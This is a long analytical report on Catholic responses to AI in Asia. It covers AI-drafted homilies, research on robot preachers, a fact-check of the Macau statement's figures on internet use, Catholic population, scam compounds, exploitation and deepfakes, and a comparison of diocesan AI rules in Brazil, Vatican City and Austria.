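An AI draft has much in common with a sermon from a printed collection. A priest who reads out a printed sermon every week also lets his mind weaken from disuse, so Leo's comparison of the mind to a muscle applies to him too. But somebody prayed over the printed sermon and meant it. A language model has learned from the words of many believers, but when it produces a draft, nobody has yet believed that particular text. The priest can be the first to mean it, if he makes the effort. A printed collection also has an author and an editor who can answer for a false quotation from Aquinas.

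In weekly use, the most important difference between a printed homily and a chatbot's may be how well the text fits the parish. A printed homily is obviously general, so the preacher has to rework it for his own people. A chatbot will include last week's flood and the name of the chapel if he asks, which removes the work that would have made the text his own. His parishioners then hear what sounds like their own priest thinking about their own trouble, which makes it harder to meet Augustine's condition that the preacher not deceive.

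Taken literally, Leo's advice covers all preparation with AI, but his reasons don't apply to all of it. A priest who looks up a Greek verb with a chatbot does no more harm to his faith than if he used a dictionary, as long as he checks the answer.

### How listeners responded to robot preachers

Leo's remark that people want to see the priest's faith is partly a claim about listeners, and psychologists have tested a similar claim. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues, 2023), the best-known work, reports three studies and concerns robots more than chatbots.

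The first study took place at Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a humanoid robot called Mindar preaches a fixed sermon. The researchers questioned 398 people who had just heard either Mindar or a human priest. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they randomly assigned 239 people to hear the same sermon from a priest or from Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. At both temples, people who heard a robot found the preacher less credible and gave less money than those who heard a human. In Singapore, the robot's listeners were also less willing to share the message or hand out flyers for the temple.

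In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. The researchers told half of them that a human preacher had written it and the other half that an AI program had. Those who were told an AI wrote it found the sermon less credible, partly because they thought a program was less able to think and feel than a human.

The Singapore result is the most reliable because participants were randomly assigned to hear the robot. In Kyoto, the people who came to see Mindar may have differed from the comparison group from the start, perhaps because more of them were curious tourists. The American study is closest to the situation in parishes, but it tests the effect of believing that AI wrote a sermon, so a congregation that never finds out might not react. A priest could take this as a reason to hide his use of AI, but he could quickly lose the congregation's trust if they found out.

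None of the studies involved Asian Catholics or a priest reading an AI draft in his own voice, and each measured the response to a single sermon. They support Leo's view of what listeners want, but they cannot test his view that a homily shares faith. He would still object that Pepper had no faith to share even if the worshippers in Singapore had liked the robot.

By September 2026, people were taking spiritual questions to AI in private. Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* describes a report on people who ask AI about grief, morality and the meaning of life, and on experts who warn of emotional dependency. Such dependency is close to the danger in paragraph 100 of the encyclical. Expert warnings cannot establish how common it is, so researchers would have to follow users over months or years to find out.

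### The case for using it

The best case for AI in church work is that it could help Catholics who now get very little pastoral care. Catholics are a small minority in most of Asia, and a family in a remote village may see a priest only a few times a year. On other Sundays a lay catechist may lead the prayers, perhaps with little training and a Bible in his second language. A domestic worker who has moved abroad may find nobody in the local parish who speaks her language. What AI can offer these people should be compared with what they have now, which is an old booklet or nothing, rather than with a good homily from a priest who knows them.

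Catholics also believe they have a duty to reach such people. The Daughters of St. Paul's *AI and Evangelization* quotes Pope Paul VI's line that the Church "exists in order to evangelize", and the sisters add that Catholics must communicate the message as well as live it. The study group of the Synod of Bishops wants missionaries to use the opportunities of digital culture while facing its risks directly. In Shiner (2026), *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, the head of a Catholic AI company goes much further and suggests that AI could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". The company has a commercial interest in that claim, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight.

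There is also a theological case for using AI. In the Vatican's *The Pope's G7 Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Francis begins with a verse from Exodus about God giving people skill in every craft, and he traces AI to this "God-given creative potential". Paragraph 37 of *Antiqua et nova* describes all technological achievements as ultimately gifts from God. In paragraph 9 of the encyclical, Leo compares scientific discoveries to the talents in Jesus's parable, in which a master condemns the servant who buried his. On this view, a diocese is accountable for refusing a useful tool out of caution.

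Cardinal Stephen Chow of Hong Kong supports this side less clearly than he first appears to. His opening homily at the Hong Kong meeting, as printed in Sunday Examiner's *Sound ethical standards and professionalism needed Cardinal Stephen says* (2025), does not contain the "gift from God" remark that Light of Truth reported, so he may have made it elsewhere. In the printed homily, Chow is wary. He speaks of the "inevitable involvement of AI", doubts that anyone can still trust the Cantonese saying that a picture shows the truth, and asks Catholic communicators to speak from conscience. Someone can see AI as a gift and still be wary of it. Straight after the remark about gifts in paragraph 37, the departments add that people must use their abilities for the higher purpose for which God gave them.

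The case for using AI is strongest in translation, because the homily is still a believer's witness. When software translates a Filipino bishop's homily into Korean, a believer still wrote it and still means it. The next strongest case is for answering factual questions about doctrine, if someone competent checks the answers. The case weakens as AI is used more for companionship and counsel. Leo thinks simulated care is especially risky where real relationships are missing, as they are for many of the isolated Catholics whom AI is supposed to help. A chatbot might be the best help available to them and also the most likely to leave them isolated.

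If a catechist uses AI to prepare, his neighbours still learn from a person, and he is better informed. Giving them all an app on their phones might instead give them a reason to stay at home.

### The case for keeping it out

A Catholic who wants no AI at all in preaching and pastoral care can argue from the same documents. Leo asked the priests of Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI, and he did not suggest limited use instead. In paragraph 100 he writes that easy results encourage "the search for ready-made answers", and a tired priest who asks AI about a Greek verb on a Saturday night would find it hard to stop there. A complete ban is also easier to follow and to explain to parishioners than a scale of permitted uses.

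Pastoral care also involves confidential matters. A priest who asks a chatbot for advice about a couple's troubles may be disclosing them to a company. Some of AI's harms are also out of the parish's sight. Leo mentions the "hidden, often exploited workers" behind AI systems in paragraph 109 and the systems' use of energy and water in paragraph 101. In September 2026 he warned against delegating to algorithms what belongs to human conscience, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Papa Leone*. Deciding what a grieving family needs to hear surely belongs to human conscience.

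These are good reasons for an individual priest, who gives up little by acting on them, but they are less convincing as a rule for everyone. A ban on entering confidential information would protect the couple and still allow translation. The objection about hidden labour and energy would apply to AI in the diocesan finance office as well as in preaching. Leo does not call for a general refusal. He asks for a slower pace "at times" in paragraph 106, and in paragraph 110 he writes that disarming technology does not mean rejecting it. A bishop who banned every use would be deciding for the domestic worker who cannot follow the homily, and she would lose more than he would.

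## How well documented are the harms and figures the statement cites?

Most of the harms in the Macau statement are real, and the evidence is strongest for trafficking into scam compounds. Its figures are less reliable. Asia probably has about 60% of the world's internet users, not two thirds, and the English text gives a Catholic share of Asia's population more than three times the real one. It is much harder to say how much AI contributes to the harms, because most of the numbers cover online crime or data centres as a whole.

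In the table, "well supported" means the claim holds as the participants worded it. "Partly supported" means the claim's main point is sound, but it goes beyond the evidence in its scale, wording or link to AI.

| Claim | Grade | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Asia has two thirds of the world's six billion internet users | Partly supported | The total is right, but Asia's share is nearer 60% |
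| Asia has the largest offline populations | Well supported | Africa has a much larger share of its people offline |
| Catholics are 11% of Asia (English text) | Wrong | The figure is Asia's share of the world's Catholics |
| Catholics are 3% of Asia (Italian text) | Well supported | None that matters |
| Gangs traffic people into scam compounds | Well supported | The compounds grew up without AI |
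| Online sexual exploitation | Well supported | Much of it needs only a phone and a money transfer |
| Deepfakes undermine truth | Partly supported | Frauds are on record, but wider effects on belief are hard to measure |
| Exploitative labour and traumatic content moderation | Partly supported | Good evidence of cases, less of how common they are in Asia |
| Environmental destruction | Partly supported | Data centres strain local supplies, but AI is only one of their uses |

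### How many Asians are online?

The participants took their total for internet users from DataReportal, a website that compiles digital statistics, and it is correct. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts the number at just over six billion in October 2025. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reached the same total in *Measuring digital development* (2025).

The ITU found that 77% of people in Asia and the Pacific use the internet. *Catholic Church Statistics 2025* (Grazini and Mainoldi, 2025) gives Asia's population as 4.68 billion in mid-2023, a figure from the Vatican's statistical yearbook. If 77% of those people are online, Asia has about 3.6 billion users, or 60% of the world's six billion. The participants' figure of two thirds would require about 85% of Asians to be online.

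This is a rough calculation. ITU's *State of digital development and trends in Asia and the Pacific* (2025) includes Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands in its region but leaves out the Arab states, Turkey and Central Asia. Asia's population has also grown since 2023. Neither point changes the answer much. A different estimate of internet use would matter more. EMARKETER's *Data Drop* puts only 65.8% of Asia-Pacific online in 2025, which would lower Asia's share to about half.

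Nobody knows Asia's share of the world's internet users to within a percentage point or two, and India is a large part of the uncertainty. A government survey put internet use there at 70%, a few months after the research firm Kantar and an Indian industry association had reported 58.4%. The difference is about 170 million users, nearly 3% of the world total. DataReportal adopted the higher figure but warns that these people did not suddenly come online. On the ITU's advice, it also applied the survey's result to the whole population, although the survey covered only people aged 15 and over.

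The fraction may come from a different statistic, though this is a guess. In the press release for the same figures, Meltwater and We Are Social's *Digital 2026* (2025), "more than two-thirds" is the share of the world's population that uses social media, and someone drafting the statement could easily have carried it over.

The claim about offline populations is sound. By the same arithmetic, about 1.1 billion Asians do not use the internet, roughly half of the 2.2 billion people offline worldwide. (A subheading in DataReportal's article gives 2.5 billion, which contradicts the text beneath it.) India has the most people offline, more than 440 million, followed by Pakistan with almost 140 million. China is fourth, behind Nigeria, with close to 120 million. The worldwide total had hardly changed by October 2026, when DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* counted 2.17 billion people offline,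 most of them in Southern Asia and Africa. However, Africans are far less likely than Asians to be online, with the ITU putting internet use in Africa at just 36%.

The gap in internet use between men and women in Asia also matters to a Church that plans to meet people online. The ITU measures this gap by dividing the percentage of women who use the internet by the percentage of men who do. In Asia-Pacific, this ratio was 0.91 in 2025, slightly worse than 0.92 in 2019. Worldwide, 85% of urban residents are online, compared with 58% of rural residents. Moving parish teaching to a website would therefore lose more women than men, and more villagers than townspeople.

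### How many Asians are Catholic?

The figure is 11% in AsiaNews's English text but 3% in its Italian text, although both cite the Vatican yearbook for 2023.

The Italian text is right. According to Grazini and Mainoldi, 155.2 million of Asia's 4.68 billion people were Catholic, or 3.3%. They made up 11% of the world's 1.405 billion Catholics. Whoever wrote the English text evidently mistook that 11% for the Catholic share of Asia's population. If 11% of Asians were Catholic, there would be about 515 million of them.

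The mistake is easy to make because church statisticians publish the two percentages close together. Comboni Missionaries' *Catholics growing in Africa* reproduces the 2024 data, in which Asia has 11.0% of the world's Catholics and 3.3 Catholics per 100 inhabitants. Asia's share of the world's Catholics has been stable for years. AsiaNews' *One out of every nine Catholics today lives in Asia* gives the same proportion for the 2021 yearbook.

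The 3.3% share may leave out Catholics in China. *Vatican statistics show continued growth in number of Catholics worldwide*, an article on the 2019 yearbook, notes that the figures for Asia exclude China. A population of 4.68 billion is too large to leave China out, so if the exclusion still applies, it must apply only to the number of Catholics. The true share would then be slightly higher, but even another 20 million Catholics would raise it only to 3.7%.

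The error weakened the participants' own argument that most Asians will first meet the Church on a screen because Catholics are so few. At 11%, one Asian in nine would be Catholic, and a great many people would have a Catholic colleague or neighbour. The correct figure of 3.3% is about one in thirty, and by the yearbook's figures Asia has only one priest for every 43,849 people. This lower share makes a first meeting on a screen more likely, even with 5.7 million children in Asia's Catholic primary schools and 1,166 Catholic hospitals.

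### Scam compounds

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is the fullest recent account of the compounds. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) summarizes its main findings. Recruiters offer well-paid jobs abroad. When the recruits arrive, their employers take their passports and give them targets. A Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. A Sri Lankan who missed monthly targets spent hours immersed in what survivors called a water prison. Some gangs showed workers' families the abuse on video calls to make them pay a ransom.

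According to Scroll.in, the office got these details mainly from 19 victims, four of them women, between July and September, and published its findings the following February. The victims came from ten countries, including India, Syria and Zimbabwe, and all had suffered or seen mistreatment that the office considers torture. Their accounts are strong evidence of what happens inside the compounds, but they can't establish how many other people are there.

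The office relied on other estimates it found credible, which put the number of people in scam operations across Southeast Asia at 300,000 or more. The figure includes everyone who works in them, so it probably covers some who came willingly. Victims came from at least 66 countries. The compounds' locations are easier to check because many are visible from the air. Satellite images place 74% of them in the Mekong region, which includes Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia.

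The money is much harder to estimate. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023, as reported in JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024). Its estimate for 2025 is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to NDTV. (JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) prints the lower figure as $8.3 billion, almost certainly because a digit dropped out.)

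The estimates imply that losses at least doubled in two years, but the later one also covers Australia and New Zealand. Those countries have too few people to explain much of the increase, though a change in method could explain a lot of it. The UN's figures are also hard to reconcile. The human rights office cites about $64 billion as the scam industry's annual revenue worldwide, which is less than the UNODC's lowest estimate of victims' losses in one part of the world in 2025. The estimates may refer to different years, and many scammers work outside the compounds. The figures are good enough to show that the industry is enormous, but not to measure its growth.

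AI did not create this industry. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* reports that in August 2023 the UN human rights office had credible estimates that gangs may have been forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia to run scams. The gangs did not need a chatbot to fill their compounds, and they could not have built compounds on that scale in the nine months since ChatGPT's release.

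The UNODC has documented criminals using generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound or video), deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. The UNODC also reported a 600% rise in deepfake-related content connected to crime in Southeast Asia in the first half of 2024. That percentage doesn't show how much content there was, since an increase from ten items to seventy would also be 600%. The loss estimates cover all scams, whether or not they involved AI.

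It isn't clear whether AI will lead gangs to traffic more people or fewer. A gang needs fewer captives if software can write the messages, but has a reason to hold more if software makes each captive more profitable.

### How a compound deceives someone

Different units in a compound find targets, write scripts and move money, Mishra reports. A common fraud combines romance with a fake investment. AI can help at several points:

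1. A worker contacts strangers through social media or a message that seems to have reached the wrong number. The profile shows an attractive, successful person who doesn't exist. AI can produce the photographs, so nobody can find the originals by searching the web.
2. When someone answers, a language model suggests replies that suit the invented character. It can keep up a friendly tone for weeks, and one worker can manage many more conversations than before.
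3. Translation software removes the language barrier. A man from Bangladesh who speaks no Japanese can write to a retired teacher in Osaka, and she will see few of the mistakes that used to give scammers away.
4. The teacher asks for a video call. Face-swapping software replaces the worker's face with the one in the photographs while he talks. Gangs used to hire models for such calls.
5. The new friend mentions an investment, and a fake trading website shows the teacher's first small deposit growing. She sends more. When she tries to withdraw it, the website demands a fee or stops responding.
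6. The gang moves the money through other people's bank accounts, turns it into cryptocurrency (digital money that people can send without a bank) and later brings it back into the banking system.

AI makes the conversation cheaper and the video call more convincing. It helps the gang much less with the last step, which still depends on bank accounts. A bank can stop the fraud by holding an unusual transfer for a day, however realistic the fake face was. Victims can also protect themselves by telling someone they trust before sending any money, though scammers work hard to prevent this.

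### Sexual exploitation online

The Philippines is the best-known case in Asia. In a typical offence, a relative or neighbour abuses a child in front of a camera while a customer abroad watches and pays. The International Justice Mission, a Christian charity, and the University of Nottingham estimated in 2023 that nearly half a million Filipino children, about one in a hundred, had been victims of trafficking to produce new sexual abuse material in the previous year. The researchers asked a national sample of adults about people they knew and calculated a total from the answers. This method can uncover unreported crimes, but it depends on how much people know about their neighbours, so the total could be much too high or much too low.

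Offenders can do all of this without AI. They need a phone, an internet connection and a way to receive money, all of which were common in the Philippines long before chatbots. Poverty and demand from abroad contribute far more to the problem than AI does.

AI adds a different kind of abuse, in which an offender can turn an ordinary photograph of a child from a school's web page into a sexual image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it taken down, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. These figures are worldwide and count only what its analysts came across, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise. The fakes also take up police time, because investigators have to find out whether there is a real child to rescue.

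OCCRP reports that the UNODC treats online child exploitation as part of the same criminal economy as the scams. Women who got out of the scam compounds told the UN human rights office of rape and forced prostitution, and sexual violence there has reportedly increased since 2024.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes have done their most measurable damage through fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. Cases like this are easy to document because someone has lost a definite sum and gone to the police.

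The harm to elections is harder to judge. Before Indonesia's vote in February 2024, a senior member of the Golkar party posted an AI-made video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, urged people to support the party's candidates. Millions of people saw it, but few can have believed that Suharto was alive, so the video was closer to an advertisement than a deception. Nobody has shown that it changed the result. A realistic fake of a living candidate, released just before a vote, would be more dangerous.

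Church leaders are tempting targets for AI impersonation because people trust them and many hours of their speech are online. In May 2025, soon after Leo XIV's election, Vatican News disowned a long video in which he appeared to praise Burkina Faso's military ruler. The same technique would work on an Asian bishop, and Catholics in a small diocese might have no quick way to check whether a video was real.

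The participants' claim that deepfakes are "undermining truth" goes further than any of these cases. They may well be right, because once people know that any recording could be fake, a politician can dismiss a real one, and a parishioner may stop believing a genuine warning from the diocese. But people lose trust for many reasons, and it would take years of surveys to work out how much deepfakes contribute.

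### The hidden costs

The participants gave no numbers for the "hidden costs of AI". Exploitative labour is the item on their list most clearly caused by AI. Companies that train AI models need people to label pictures, compare answers and correct mistakes, and much of this work exists only because of AI. Workers in Asia do a lot of it.

In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had done such work for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Like the UN's 19 interviews, this is good evidence that the practice exists but poor evidence of how common it is. A pay rate that is shocking in San Francisco may be decent in a provincial Philippine town, but workers who aren't paid for finished work have a grievance in either place.

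Social media companies have employed content moderators since before the AI boom, many of them in Manila and in Indian cities. The clearest acknowledgment of the harm came in the United States, where Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. There is no reason to think violent images do less harm to moderators in Manila, who usually work for contractors and are less likely to win a settlement. AI companies have added to this work, because people must read the worst material before a model can be trained to refuse it. AI filters can also spare moderators some of this work, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

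"Environmental destruction" is the participants' strongest phrase and the hardest to defend as written. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, about a quarter of it in China. That figure includes uses other than AI, such as storing photographs, streaming films and processing bank payments. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, largely because of the electricity they used.

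AI is still a main reason companies are building so many more data centres, and a national or worldwide percentage doesn't show the strain on particular places. A data centre that evaporates water to cool its machines may have little effect beside a large river but a serious one in a town that already rations water in the dry season. The participants' claim would have been stronger if they had named a place. The word "destruction" fits a coal mine that a power company opens to supply new data centres better than a diocese's use of a translation program.

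### What a church rule could change

A rule on how priests use AI would do nothing for the people in the compounds. Helping them depends on governments, some of which are part of the problem. Victims told the UN human rights office that immigration officers hurried them through the airport and that police came to the compounds to collect payments from managers. A raid on the Thailand-Myanmar border in February 2025 freed some 7,000 people, but gangs often reopen or move after such raids. An April 2025 UNODC press release, published by Scoop as *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, described the same pattern, with gangs expanding into remote areas and other parts of the world as police pressure rises.

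Social media companies can also help stop online scams, because scammers find both workers and victims on their platforms. A platform that removes false job advertisements can disrupt both the recruitment and the fraud. In December 2025, nearly 60 countries met in Bangkok with Meta and TikTok to start a partnership against the scams, according to UN News (2026), and police forces agreed at a later summit in Vienna to work more closely on investigations.

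The Church could still help, mostly through ordinary parish work. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for safer ways to migrate for work, according to The Online Citizen's *UN report details grave abuses against people trafficked into scam centres* (2026), and parishes can at least warn people about dangerous offers. The Church has 372,533 catechists in Asia, and many live in the villages where recruiters look for workers. A catechist who hears that a young man has been offered a well-paid typing job in Cambodia can tell him that such offers sometimes lead to scam centres. Survivors also need help when they return, many of them in debt. Neighbours or officials may treat them as criminals because they defrauded people under threat of torture. A parish can refuse to treat them that way and can support the UN's call for laws that protect trafficking victims from prosecution.

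Pastoral safeguards, in the participants' sense, could help most against deepfakes. A diocese could publish the only bank accounts it uses for donations and promise never to ask for money by private message. It could also require its finance office to call the bishop back on a known number before acting on an urgent request, even after a video call. These rules cost almost nothing and work equally well against forged letters.

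Parishes post pictures of First Communion classes and altar servers, often with the children's names. Anyone can now turn such a picture into something vile, so a conference could also tell parishes to ask parents first, leave out the names and use group photographs taken from a distance. These steps would not protect a child whose uncle is selling video calls from the next room. Her best protection is a teacher or priest who notices that something is wrong and reports it, and police who respond.

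The Church has least influence over the data workers and the power stations, though it has some because Catholic schools, universities and hospitals buy a lot of software. A large diocese or a Catholic university could ask a supplier who labels its data, what those workers earn and where its data centres get their water. One parish asking would get no answer, so bishops' conferences would do better to ask together. The companies are also largely responsible for the misrepresentation of Asian religions, although churches can supply better texts. Bishops have full control only over generated homilies.

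## What rules on AI have bishops and dioceses adopted, and what could Asian churches copy?

Bishops in Brazil and Austria have adopted rules on AI, and so has the government of Vatican City. Asian churches could copy much of this, especially the Brazilian requirements that a person check what AI produces and that nobody fake a priest's face or voice. The Brazilian and Vatican texts give much less guidance on chatbots that talk directly to parishioners, or on the private details that church staff type into chatbots, so Asian bishops would have to write those rules themselves.

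None of the bishops' conferences of the Philippines, India, Korea or Japan appears to have published rules of this kind yet.

### The rules so far

Archbishop Josafá Menezes da Silva of Aracaju, in north-eastern Brazil, issued rules in August 2026 for using AI in his archdiocese's communications. Narjara reports in *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications* that he addressed them to clergy, lay ministers and all the faithful. The rules are mostly about images, and the nine uses of AI they allow are all graphic design tasks, such as making backgrounds, suggesting layouts and working with colours.

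The digital media guidelines from the Arquidiocese de São Paulo (2026) go much further. Cardinal Odilo Scherer approved them for clergy, seminarians, parish communication teams and anyone else who speaks online in the Church's name. They end with 32 practical guidelines, most of them about ordinary social media. Only four deal mainly with AI, but several others apply to it just as well.

Vatican City's AI rules are a state decree, in force since 1 January 2025. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) cover the Governorate, the city state's administration, along with its courts, staff and suppliers. They do not bind dioceses in Asia or elsewhere. Catholic World Report's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* (2025) notes that they also do not apply to the whole Roman Curia, the departments that help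 the pope govern the worldwide Church.

The Austrian bishops adopted their first rules on AI at their autumn meeting in Salzburg, and EWTN News' *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026) reported this two weeks after the Macau meeting. The rules allow AI in worship, preaching and the care of parishioners, but only to support the people who do that work. This is the closest match to what the participants in Macau requested, because the bishops of a whole country acted together. A bishops' conference can rarely make binding law on a subject like AI, so the rules probably depend on each Austrian bishop to apply them in his own diocese.

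About 70 Philippine bishops attended an orientation on AI in Manila in January 2026, where they heard about its uses and its moral and security risks, according to SunStar's *70 bishops attend AI seminar in Manila* (2026). The bishops said AI should serve human encounter and not replace it, Catholic World Report's *Philippine bishops* (2026) reported.

Archbishop Rex Andrew Alarcon of Caceres, who had succeeded Maralit as chairman of the Philippine bishops' communications commission, spoke about AI on 3 October to a congress of Catholic media workers in Cebu. He asked for communicators who are "not simply fast, but faithful", according to Interaksyon's *Archbishop urges Catholic communicators to put human dignity first in AI age* (2026). He also accepted that there is "no other way but to engage" with AI, since people already use it in almost every part of life. The speech set no binding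 rules for Catholic media.

| | Scope | Main prohibitions | Disclosure | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aracaju | Archdiocesan communications | Faking the face, voice or actions of a real person | Label all AI content | Before publishing any AI artwork | No penalties reported |
| São Paulo | Anyone who speaks online for the Church | Misleading images; letting AI replace personal judgement or authorship | When AI use is significant or could raise doubts | By a qualified person, for all AI material | Contact with the archdiocese's communications office; no penalties in the practical guidelines |
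| Vatican City | City administration, courts, staff and suppliers | Discrimination, harmful manipulation, shutting out disabled people, uses that conflict with the Church's mission | Mark AI-made content "IA" | A person makes administrative and court decisions | A commission monitors use and reports every six months |
| Alarcon's appeal | Catholic communicators | None | None | None | None |

### Faces and voices

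The two Brazilian texts are clearest about deception. Menezes bans AI images of a priest in a situation that never happened, and audio that imitates someone's voice in a message the person did not give. He also bans significantly changing a real person's features, which would cover a parish that uses AI to make its elderly pastor look much younger.

São Paulo's guidelines also cover the dead. Christians have always painted saints whose faces nobody knows, and the archdiocese allows AI pictures of saints for teaching or devotion, provided they aren't so realistic that people take them for photographs. For example, an AI picture of Saint Francis Xavier landing in Japan would be acceptable if it was obviously in the style of a painting, but not if it looked like a photograph.

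An Asian diocese should not copy the ban on imitated voices word for word. Software can now translate a bishop's recorded homily and play it in a voice close to his own, which would be very useful to a church with a dozen languages. Menezes forbids a simulated voice only in a message the person did not originally deliver, which leaves unclear whether a bishop's homily may be played in Tamil if he gave it in another language. A better rule would allow a translated voice if the speaker agrees, someone who knows both languages checks the translation, and listeners know the voice is computer-generated.

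The texts also differ on labels. Menezes wants them on everything that AI generates or manipulates, especially when it could change how people see reality. This rule is simple, but people soon stop noticing a label that appears on every poster with an AI background. São Paulo asks for a label only when AI has significantly shaped the result or could make people doubt that it is authentic. This exempts such posters, but leaves the decision to people who may prefer not to add a label. Parishes could reasonably label every realistic picture, recording and video, but not poster backgrounds.

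Review can also catch obvious mistakes. *Should you use A.I. for your church bulletin?* (Maraist, 2026) reports that parishes increasingly make their flyers with AI. The version published in Catholic Standard, *Experts see promise in AI as tool for parish flyers, promotions*, describes a volunteer in Virginia who looked closely at an advertisement for a parish women's group and saw a cluster of hands in one woman's lap.

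In *A Pascom e a inteligência artificial*, published in the Brazilian magazine Ave Maria, Fachini (2026) tells parish communication teams not to replace the community's real faces, voices and stories with artificial images. Labelling these images prevents deception, but a flyer showing an imaginary congregation still leaves out the people who come on Sundays.

### Homilies

São Paulo has the most detailed rules on preaching. A priest may use AI to organise material or revise a text, but not to replace his own theological study or authorship. The guidelines repeat Pope Leo's advice to the priests of Rome and add that nobody can delegate the communication of faith to an automated system. The Austrian bishops similarly limited AI to a supporting role. Menezes's rules, as Narjara reports them, do not mention preaching, and neither does the Vatican decree, which governs a civil administration.

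"Support" is hard to define. A priest who asks a chatbot for five thoughts on the Good Samaritan, keeps one and writes the rest himself has had some help, but if he asks for a complete homily and changes only the greeting, he has not written it. Most real cases will fall between these two, and neither São Paulo's wording nor the Austrian limit settles them.

A bishops' conference could make the rule on homilies clearer by requiring a priest to pray over the readings and write his own draft before he uses AI. He could then ask it to check a fact, shorten the text or correct his grammar in a second language. This would be stricter than a general appeal to priests to write their own homilies, and a priest would at least know when he had broken it. Bishops do not see their priests drafting, so any rule about homilies depends mostly on the priest's conscience.

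### Confidences, children and jobs

São Paulo's guidelines forbid priests to use anything from a confession, even indirectly. The archdiocese warns that a story without names can still identify somebody in a small community, and it asks for similar discretion about spiritual direction.

But the rules were written with publication in mind, and a priest who types a couple's troubles into a chatbot is sharing them with a company without publishing them. The 32 practical guidelines do not mention this. A strict reader could treat it as disclosure, but a priest in a hurry could easily convince himself that it isn't. Vatican City comes closer to covering it in article 5 of its decree, which applies the state's data protection rules whenever an AI system handles personal data. A diocese without such rules could begin with a one-sentence ban on entering anything learned in confession, spiritual direction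 or counselling into an AI tool, even without names.

São Paulo requires parishes to follow the law and use pastoral judgement before publishing anything that identifies a minor. This helps protect children's pictures but does little for a child who confides in a chatbot. Radio Veritas Asia's *Philippine Bishop Warns of AI-Driven Crisis of Accompaniment Among Youth* (2026) reports that Bishop Bartolome Santos of Iba, in the Philippines, warned in June 2026 that AI was adding to a crisis of "accompaniment" among the young. Accompaniment means the personal company and guidance that help someone grow in faith. São Paulo's practical guidelines contain no rule on whether a parish may offer a chatbot to a twelve-year-old, and Narjara reports none from Aracaju.

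Church workers' jobs get the least protection. Article 11 of the Vatican decree lets the Governorate use AI to train staff and make workplaces safer. Hiring must be transparent and non-discriminatory, and managers keep the power to decide. Article 10 adds that AI should support administrative staff and make good use of their skills, but neither article would stop the Governorate from employing fewer translators.

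Bishops have said more about other employers' workers than about their own. In a Labor Day statement, Archbishop Borys Gudziak stressed the need to protect workers' rights during the "AI revolution", according to the USCCB. A diocese that agrees could promise to consult its own translators, secretaries and catechists before an AI system takes over their tasks. That would not save every job, and some money spent on typing might do more good elsewhere, but staff would have a say before the decision.

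### One parish office, three uses

A parish near Kuala Lumpur might have Masses in English, Tamil and Mandarin, one priest, a part-time secretary and an office subscription to a chatbot.

On Thursday the secretary uses AI to translate the bulletin from English. São Paulo's rules would allow this if a qualified person reviews the translation and takes responsibility for it. They would probably also require a note to readers, because AI shaped the final text. Menezes requires human review only for artwork, but his labelling rule covers all AI content. The text would carry the letters "IA" under the Vatican rules.

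If nobody in the parish office reads Tamil, nobody there can check whether "the Mass for the dead" has been badly mistranslated, and the rules do not provide for a parish without a qualified reviewer. A Tamil-speaking parishioner who could spend ten minutes checking the translation on Friday would solve the problem. The bulletin also lists the sick by name, and the Brazilian rules do not mention sending those names to an AI company. The secretary can remove the names before using the AI and add them back afterwards.

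On Friday the priest asks the chatbot for homily notes. If he wants help arranging thoughts he has already written down, São Paulo's rules and the Austrian framework would both allow it. If the chatbot supplies the thoughts, its use is much harder to justify under either. It is unclear whether he must tell the congregation he used AI. São Paulo requires disclosure of significant use, but that rule was written for published content, above all audiovisual material, and doesn't fit a homily spoken once in a church well. The case for telling people is stronger if the parish streams the Mass.

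At 11.40 on Saturday night, a woman writes in the chat window on a parish website that her husband has left and she cannot see the point of going on. The chatbot replies within seconds.

São Paulo's guidelines rule out chat applications for spiritual direction, counselling or sensitive pastoral situations. They accept digital contact as a first welcome, after which someone should guide the person to a meeting or a more protected setting. The archdiocese had in mind priests and volunteers who answer messages, but the rule makes at least as much sense for a chatbot. The Austrian limit also weighs against leaving this woman alone with a chatbot, because the chatbot would not be supporting anyone's pastoral care. Menezes's rules would also forbid the parish from giving the chatbot the priest's face or voice.

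The main safeguard in both Brazilian texts is human review before publication. This cannot work for a live chatbot because no one can read its answers before users see them, so the parish has to decide beforehand what the chatbot may discuss and what makes it stop.

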